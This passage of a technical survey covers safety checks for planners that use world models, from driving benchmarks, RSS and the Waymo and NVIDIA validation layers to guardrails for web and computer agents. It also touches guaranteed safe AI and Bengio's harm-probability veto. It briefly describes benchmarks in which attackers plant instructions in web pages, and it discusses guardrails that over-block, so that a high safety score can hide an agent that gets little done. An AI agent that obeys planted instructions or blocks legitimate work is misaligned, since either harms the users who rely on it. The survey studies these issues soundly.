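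WoTE's 88.3 dates from early 2025, and researchers have since tested many other designs on NAVSIM, so it should not be read as the current best. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) concentrates on scoring trajectories, *DriveFuture* (2026) uses a latent world model, and *BLUE* (2026) is a vision-language-action model. Ranking these systems would be weak evidence about the effect of search, because they also differ in many other ways. The three-way comparison above is better evidence because it changes one part at a time.

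WoTE's total score also rose with more candidates, from 84.5 with 64 trajectories to 85.6 with 256. In another test, the researchers left the trajectories unadjusted, and the score of a planner trained on 256 of them rose from 84.0 to 85.3 when it was given a new set of 1,024. All these candidates came from human drives, which probably kept the larger search from exploiting the world model's errors.

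The evidence is weaker when the planner's actions affect the situations it faces next. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short routes in a simulator, where the planner acts repeatedly until the route ends. When Li, Wang and colleagues added their scoring method to TCP, an existing driving policy, the success rate rose from 30.0 to 31.4 per cent, a difference of three routes that could easily be due to chance.

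### A score that multiplies

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a scoring formula that gives safety rules a different form from the penalties and constraints in earlier cases. For each scene, the score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, and $DAC$ is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. A violation sets the corresponding term to 0, which makes the whole score 0. $EP$ measures progress along the route relative to a rule-based reference planner, and $C$ measures comfort. $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if the car would soon hit something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.

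Suppose one plan drives through a pedestrian crossing at full speed and hits someone, but would otherwise have a perfect average of 1. A second plan slows down and has an average of 0.6. With a weighted penalty of 0.3 for a collision, the first plan wins by 0.7 to 0.6. With the multiplied score, the first plan gets 0 because of the collision, regardless of its progress or comfort. A penalty of 1 or more would also work here, because the average can't exceed 1, but with multiplication the designer doesn't have to find the right weight.

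The multiplied score still differs from a hard constraint. If every available plan has a collision, they all score 0, whether the collision is a scrape or a fatal crash. The score can also favour a risky plan when the outcome is uncertain. A car that brakes gently and makes no progress scores 7/12, or about 0.58. A car that drives on scores 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't, assuming everything else goes well. A planner that maximises the average score would therefore drive on at any collision risk below 5/12, or about 42 per cent. A hard constraint that allowed a risk of at most 1 per cent would make it stop at any risk above that.

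Some dangerous behaviour doesn't lower the multiplied terms. Near misses count only through $TTC$, so a plan with full progress and a near miss scores 0.58, the same as the gentle stop. *DriveFuture* explains that the benchmark penalises collisions with static objects less and ignores collisions that aren't the car's fault. A second version of NAVSIM adds driving direction and traffic lights to the terms that multiply. It also doesn't penalise a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026).

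#### The same rule inside a planner

The benchmark calculates this score after simulating the trajectory, but a car choosing a trajectory has only predictions. WoTE ranks its candidates by

$$0.1 \log r_{\text{im}} + 0.5 \log r_{NC} + 0.5 \log r_{DAC} + \log(5\,r_{TTC} + 2\,r_C + 5\,r_{EP})$$

where each $r$ is a predicted score and $r_{\text{im}}$ is the similarity to expert driving. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the whole expression, which would turn the reward into a cost.) Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so this resembles the NAVSIM formula. But a weight of 0.5 takes a square root, which softens the safety terms. If the network predicts a 64 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, the candidate's score is multiplied by 0.8, so a somewhat faster trajectory can still win.

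The safety terms are also limited by the accuracy of the network's estimates. When Li, Wang and colleagues ranked candidates by the five predicted NAVSIM scores alone, WoTE scored 96.5 for avoiding collisions. When they ranked candidates only by similarity to expert driving, it scored 97.9. The explicit collision term was evidently less useful than copying people, although the explicit terms kept the car on the road surface more often. Combining the predicted scores with similarity to expert driving gave the best results for both avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

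#### What NAVSIM leaves out

NAVSIM simulates only four seconds, and the planner can't revise its plan during that time. Other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does (*S2Planner*, 2026), so if the car cuts in front of a van, the van doesn't brake. Waymo considers this kind of replay insufficient for testing.

Replay also favours the human drivers, who scored 100 for avoiding collisions, because the recorded traffic was reacting to them and not to a planner that might have taken another path. WoTE's score of 98.5 means that it caused a collision in at least 1.5 per cent of the four-second scenes. Even allowing for the replay bias and the unusual difficulty of the scenes, that rate is far too high for a car on a public road.

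### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safety rule can also work without the planner's predictions. At Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules define what a car must do to avoid causing an accident, and engineers can check any planner's output against them.

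The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

$$d_{\min} = v_r \rho + \frac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ at most. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

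Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The formula assumes the worst case within these limits.

1. The front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
2. The rear car accelerates for half a second before it responds. It travels 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second.
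3. It then brakes at only 4 m/s² and travels another 21.5²/(2 × 4) = 57.8 metres.
4. The rear car needs 68.2 metres in total, so it has to start at least 43.2 metres behind.

This is a little over two seconds of driving. If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car has to brake, even if its planner scores another trajectory higher.

Like the shield in the parking study, the RSS rule keeps a safe stop available, but it doesn't use a learned model to predict the front car. It assumes limits on what that car could do and checks that the car behind could still stop safely in the worst case within them. A planner's overly optimistic prediction that the front car will keep moving therefore doesn't affect the check.

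#### What the guarantee assumes

The RSS formula is simple enough to allow proofs about it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to show that cars obeying the rule do not collide along the direction of travel. The proof applies to cars that move as the RSS equations describe. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the rules would lead to zero accidents if all cars in traffic followed them, so this wider claim also depends on other people.

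The main criticism of RSS is that its guarantee holds only if the assumed values are right and the car perceives the road correctly. In the example, changing one value at a time gives very different minimum distances.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 62.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 62.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 14.3 m |
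| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 34.8 m |
| Front car is travelling at 18 m/s | 47.9 m |

If rain reduced the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the original 43.2-metre gap would be 19 metres too short. Engineers could assume weak brakes and slow responses everywhere, but other drivers would often move into the long gaps, and the car would have to fall back again. Someone has to choose the limits in RSS, whereas conformal prediction sets its margins from measured errors.

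The last row of the table shows a perception error. If the car measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18, the check accepts a distance that is 4.7 metres too short. If the car doesn't detect the vehicle in front at all, there is no distance to check. Researchers have worked on both weaknesses. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, cites a version of RSS for uncertain perception and a study that calibrates the formula's values from recorded human driving.

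### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo runs a robotaxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large "foundation model" with three main parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data. The second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle by the road. Both feed the third, a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. The cars run smaller models trained to reproduce the large one's behaviour.

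Waymo calls its foundation model a world model, but it doesn't disclose whether the car predicts and scores the outcomes of several trajectories, as WoTE does. Waymo says a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories the learned model generates.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and serves as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is therefore a safety filter. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, defended the general approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that competitors take a risk by relying on a single end-to-end system because even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

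Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but its descriptions leave it unclear how independent the layer is. The layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. According to the 2025 account, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on those signals, a mistake in the decoder could affect both the trajectory and the check. Latent safety filters have the same weakness when they share an encoder with the planner.

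Part of the design reduces this risk. In addition to latent states, the foundation model produces explicit lists of objects and a map of the road, which Waymo says allow trajectories to be validated on board. But the lists will also omit any cyclist the system fails to detect.

Waymo also uses what it calls a Critic to find bad driving in recorded and simulated trips, so that engineers can correct it later. The critics in TD-MPC2 and SafeDreamer have a different function. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model, so they too could share some blind spots.

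Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the layer's rules, how often it rejects a trajectory, how often it does so unnecessarily, or what the car does after a rejection.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two driving stacks side by side. According to NVIDIA's announcement, an end-to-end network does most of the driving, while a "classical" stack adds redundancy and guardrails. The CLA has Level 2 driver assistance, so a person must supervise the car and remains responsible for it.

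NVIDIA's classical stack makes decisions using fixed rules, unlike Waymo's AI-based layer. In a 2026 account of its Halos safety software, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions". They include automatic emergency braking and warnings about collisions and lane departure. Engineers can inspect such rules and test them one at a time, and the rules always give the same output for the same input. That input still comes from sensors and perception software, and some of that software is learned.

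Ali Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, gave Ksenia Se of *Turing Post* an example during a test drive in San Francisco. The end-to-end network might detect a gap in traffic and propose a right turn at a red light, but the classical stack blocks the turn if a sign forbids it. The rule applies whatever the network has learned about gaps, as long as the stack detects and reads the sign.

A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief for Halos shows the guardrails leading either to a validated plan from the end-to-end network or to a fallback plan. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's parts, according to Constellation Research (2026). Neither description explains how the evaluator weighs evidence when the two stacks disagree.

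On the drive, Se noticed some unnecessary braking and hesitation, which NVIDIA is still trying to reduce. She doesn't attribute them to either stack, but false alarms from the guardrails could be one cause.

NVIDIA says the next Mercedes-Benz S-Class will combine end-to-end AI with parallel classical software stacks. The design is intended for Level 4, where the car drives itself within set conditions and can't rely on a person to take over. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also promises "independent safety checks" alongside its Alpamayo driving model, but doesn't describe them.

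### Whether crash data can be credited to the check

Waymo has strong data on the safety of its whole system, though the figures are its own. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes, depending on severity.

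The published crash reduction doesn't measure how much the validation layer contributed. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over some distance, and Waymo's cars had 10. Without the layer, the learned driver might have had 12 crashes or 60, and the published reduction would be 90 per cent either way. The sensors, maps and choice of where to operate also affect the result.

NVIDIA's evidence has a similar problem. Kani points out in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the CLA had the best overall score of any car tested in 2025 by Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety assessment programme. That score covers crash protection as well as crash avoidance. Part of it is for emergency braking and lane keeping, so it provides some evidence that functions of this kind work, but it doesn't measure how often the classical stack catches a mistake by the end-to-end network.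 Crash statistics for the CLA wouldn't isolate this either, because the human driver also corrects the car.

Fatal crashes are too rare to settle the question quickly. In a technical brief on testing, NVIDIA puts the death rate for human drivers at one per 1 million to 10 million hours of driving. A company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its system's rate is below one per 10 million hours. Waymo's 170 million miles would be about 8.5 million hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. Comparing versions of a car with and without the check would take far longer and put people at risk.

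A company could learn more about the check by simulating what would have happened if the car had followed each rejected trajectory, then counting the crashes prevented and the trajectories that would have been harmless. It could also count the crashes that the check failed to prevent. The simulated traffic must react realistically, and the simulator must not share the driving model's mistakes. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could probably do this, but it reports no such test in its two accounts of the validation layer.

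## Web agents that imagine outcomes, and checks outside the planner

A safety check on a car can compare a trajectory with a braking distance or the edge of the road. An agent that works on websites or desktop software has no such quantity to measure, because the same click can be harmless or harmful depending on the context. Deleting old log files frees disk space, but it may destroy records an auditor will need next month. Designers of these agents therefore write safety rules in words and use a language model to judge whether an action breaks them. Many actions, such as placing an order, are also hard to undo, so an agent has good reason to predict the result before it clicks.

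### WebDreamer

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a language model as its world model. A model trained on web text has already learned roughly what happens when someone presses a search button, so it can predict outcomes without special training. The main version of WebDreamer uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

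1. The language model proposes several actions for the current page and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, it describes in words how the page would change.
3. It rates each imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The score of an action is the average over several simulations and ratings.
4. The agent executes the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again.

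WebDreamer uses model predictive control with sentences in place of latent states. Its score measures only progress on the task. It has no penalty term, hard constraint or safety filter, so an order sent to the wrong address lowers the score only if the language model detects the mistake.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent and with tree search, which explores by clicking through the real pages and then going back. The table gives their success rates. VisualWebArena has 233 tasks on private copies of websites, and the other two benchmarks each have about 100 tasks on live sites.

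| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search on real pages | 26.2% | – | – |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o as world model | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |

With GPT-4o, WebDreamer beat the reactive agent on all three benchmarks, although the gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks. Tree search did slightly better than WebDreamer on the private copies, where researchers can reset a site and replay the earlier clicks. They can't reset a live shop after placing an order, so there is no comparison with tree search on live pages. Tree search was also slower, taking about 750 seconds per task on a classified-ads site, compared with 184 for WebDreamer and 68 for the reactive agent.

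The last two rows show how much WebDreamer's results depend on the world model. Using predictions from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general model, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two benchmarks. Dreamer-7B, the same model after training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, came close to GPT-4o.

WebDreamer did best with a horizon of one step, because in longer rollouts the language model simulated clicks on elements that the predicted page would not contain. Every option then seemed to lead somewhere useful, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

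### Whether imagined outcomes still help

A later system, WebEvolver (2025), also uses its world model to generate training data for the agent. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts changes in Microsoft Office programs, first as text and then as a screenshot. It reports that an agent makes better decisions when it uses these predictions to compare actions.

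*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) observes that an accurate prediction can still be useless for choosing an action. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so a full description of the next page can hide the one change that matters. The training therefore rewards a prediction if a second language model, seeing only that prediction, can pick which of two candidate pages really came next. The trained model passed this test 80.8 per cent of the time, against 74.5 per cent for WebDreamer's trained model and 50 per cent for guessing.

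The same work measures the benefit of prediction separately from that of comparing several options. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, GPT-4o succeeded in 13.9 per cent of tasks when it proposed one action at a time. Proposing five actions and ranking them without predictions raised the success rate to 21.8 per cent, and adding predicted outcomes raised it to 28.5 per cent. Slightly more than half of the total gain came from comparing options.

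In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found no such gain from prediction on 360 desktop tasks. They rebuilt WebDreamer with a newer open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and compared it with an agent that ranked three actions without predicting their outcomes. WebDreamer's success rate ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower than the other agent's to 0.1 points higher, depending on the horizon and the number of steps allowed.

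They then replaced the predictions with real outcomes. To get these, they saved the state of the virtual computer, carried out each candidate action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. Seeing the real outcome one step ahead made almost no difference, but seeing two steps ahead raised success by 3 to 4 points. When the agents also had a tutorial for each task, even seeing the real outcomes brought no significant gain.

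A better world model can't fix this, because the agents were already using real screenshots. According to an automated review of 2,116 failures, the agents most often misjudged whether the task was finished, and next most often failed to recognise which outcome represented progress. These are scoring failures, in the terms Jia and colleagues used for robots. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one family of models, which had not been trained to use predictions, so a better-trained judge might gain more.

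### Predictive guardrails

A predictive guardrail uses a world model to look for harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. The upgrade looks harmless and solves the immediate problem, but other services on the machine depend on the old version and stop working later.

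SafePred first uses a language model to turn safety documents into a list of rules. Before each action, another language model, acting as the world model, receives the state of the screen, the recent steps, the task and the rules. It describes the action's immediate effect and its likely effect on the rest of the task, then lists any rules the action would break. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred blocks the action, gives the agent an explanation of the risk and prompts it to revise both the action and its plan.

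Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave or meet malicious instructions, while WASP uses web pages where an attacker has planted instructions. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail, judges an action from the current state alone.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: obeyed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: obeyed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
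|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred prevented most violations, and the agent also finished more tasks, probably because the explanations helped it replan. The evidence that prediction catches delayed harm is weaker. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent obeyed the rules 93.2 per cent of the time without a guardrail, which corresponds to 3 violations in 44 tasks. SafePred prevented all three and HarmonyGuard did not reduce the total, but three cases are too few to establish a difference.

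In a separate test on recorded steps, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of safe actions, compared with 5.2 per cent for HarmonyGuard and 2.5 per cent for a safety classifier from OpenAI. If these errors were independent, a task of 20 safe steps would have a 60 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm leads to a revision, so it does not necessarily end the task. But when SafePred used weaker language models as its world model, it blocked too much reasonable exploration, and in one case the agent finished fewer tasks than it did with no guardrail.

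#### A test of the veto

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how much control forecasts should have over an agent's actions. In one version, the agent could ask for a forecast and ignore it. In another, a guardrail checked actions and blocked any that it predicted would break a rule. The table compares the guardrail with no forecast on office-style digital tasks. Both measures are graded scores out of 100.

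| Agent's language model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, veto | Completion, no forecast | Completion, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The veto made all four agents safer on these tasks, but it lowered completion by up to 8.4 points and gave the models up to 6.3 times as much text to process. Optional forecasts lowered the safety score for two agents and raised it slightly for the other two. Agents often didn't request the forecasts, and *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that more capable models were less likely to do so. On simulated household tasks, the veto raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini but lowered it for the other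 three agents.

Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the forecasts given to the Qwen agent. Replacing them with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered completion by 10.5. With inverted forecasts, safety reached 90.1 while completion fell to 13.7. As with some of SafeDreamer's robots, an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is weak evidence that a guardrail accurately predicted anything.

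Forecasts of rule-breaking also became less reliable further ahead. Several models missed many more risky actions beyond the first step, but their overall accuracy held up because most actions were safe. Testing each action in a separate copy of the environment, which shows its true immediate effect, did no better than forecasting. The Qwen agent scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion. Some violations came later in the task.

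### Guaranteed safe AI

In these guardrails, one language model judges whether another's action is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, instead proposes a check that produces a quantitative guarantee. The check uses a world model that describes what the AI system's actions could do, a safety specification that defines a property the system must satisfy, and a verifier that establishes that the system satisfies it according to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

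Suppose an agent proposes a script to free disk space, and the specification forbids deleting another user's files. The world model describes the files and the effect of each command. If it allows three outcomes for a command, the verifier has to check all three. The script runs only if none of them breaks the rule, however much space it would free.

SLS², the planner with calibrated error tubes, has a similar structure on a small scale. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to much more capable systems. Their world model should cover every potential effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too many effects rather than too few.

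### A veto on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and his colleagues ask what a guardrail should do when it doesn't know which world model is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a guardrail that considers many theories of the world and updates the probability of each from observations. It blocks an action $a$ if

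$$\max_{\tau \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, a) > C$$

Here $I_\alpha$ is the set of theories that remain plausible, $\alpha$ controls how plausible a theory must be to stay in the set, and $C$ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. The guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory in the set because the true theory might be in the set but not be the most likely one.

In the Python example, suppose the guardrail assigns a 90 per cent probability to the theory that nothing else uses the old version, and 10 per cent to the theory that other services depend on it. The upgrade has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm under the first theory and a 50 per cent chance under the second, so the average probability of harm is about 5 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, a guardrail that used the average would allow the upgrade. The cautious one would block it if it counted the second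 theory as plausible.

The veto does not depend on the project's value, whereas a planner would weigh a penalty in its score against that value. If harm had a weight of 100, the upgrade's expected penalty would be about 5, and a planner that scored finishing the project at 10 would go ahead.

But a veto allows every action whose risk is below its threshold, and these risks accumulate. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of harm, has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a simple simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among actions that could kill it. A guardrail that used the true probabilities almost eliminated deaths when the threshold $C$ was small enough, but deaths were common when $C$ was 0.1.

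The cautious guardrail depended strongly on $\alpha$. With a small $\alpha$, it kept more theories and tended to overestimate harm, which makes false alarms more likely. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing harm. The designer has to choose $C$ and $\alpha$ instead of a weight.

### Objections and replies

Both proposals still need a definition of harm. "Delete no file that another user owns" is easy to formalise, but "do nothing that a reasonable person would regret" is not. Omitting a harm from a specification has the same effect as omitting it from LeCun's intrinsic cost. A specification is still somewhat easier to write than a cost, because it only has to state a property that the system must satisfy, not rank every outcome that people might want. This helps most in narrow domains, where engineers can list the failures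 that matter.

Bengio proposes estimating the harm with an AI system that understands people. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes a predictor that, like a psychologist, treats what people write as evidence about them and not as truth. A guardrail could use it to estimate whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm. Nobody would have to write a complete definition of harm, but the guardrail would depend on what the predictor had learned to count as harm.

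The other main objection is that a proof covers only what the model represents. A verifier could prove that the disk-cleaning script deletes only the user's own files, but if the model omits that a colleague relies on one of them, the script could still destroy the colleague's work. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or execution.

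Dalrymple and colleagues try to deal with this by requiring the model to include too many effects. The model needs only enough detail for the specification, but if it includes an unlikely outcome, the verifier has to account for it. A model in which any click might do anything would never miss a danger, but the verifier couldn't approve anything. Designers also can't deliberately include an effect they haven't thought of. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models whose error researchers can measure, so that an agent can detect and correct departures from its specification as it works. That would expose some gaps in the model, but possibly only after the agent had acted.

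### ARIA and LawZero in 2026

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple originally led the programme, which set out to build a platform for formal world models, specifications and proofs, and funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect society's values. A separate part was to develop the machine learning needed to use the platform.

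In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the next phase of the machine-learning work because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon (ARIA, 2025). Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and its May 2026 thesis focuses on tools and cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of production software and hardware, including software to contain AI agents. Code suits the method because a program's rules are written down and a formal model can match them closely. Success with code would be weaker evidence that the method works for harms that depend on how people react.

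Bengio founded LawZero, a small non-profit in Montreal, in 2025 to build the predictor, which he calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) announced a formal safety case for a system that makes honest predictions without having goals. If the system worked, the guardrail would have no goals that could bias it towards the agent's plan.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio acknowledges that the predictor may withhold knowledge, but argues that it will not lie and that people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. A guardrail could allow for withheld knowledge by blocking every action unless the predictor is confident that it is safe, though this would add false alarms.

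He has since extended the design and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late, because frontier systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.
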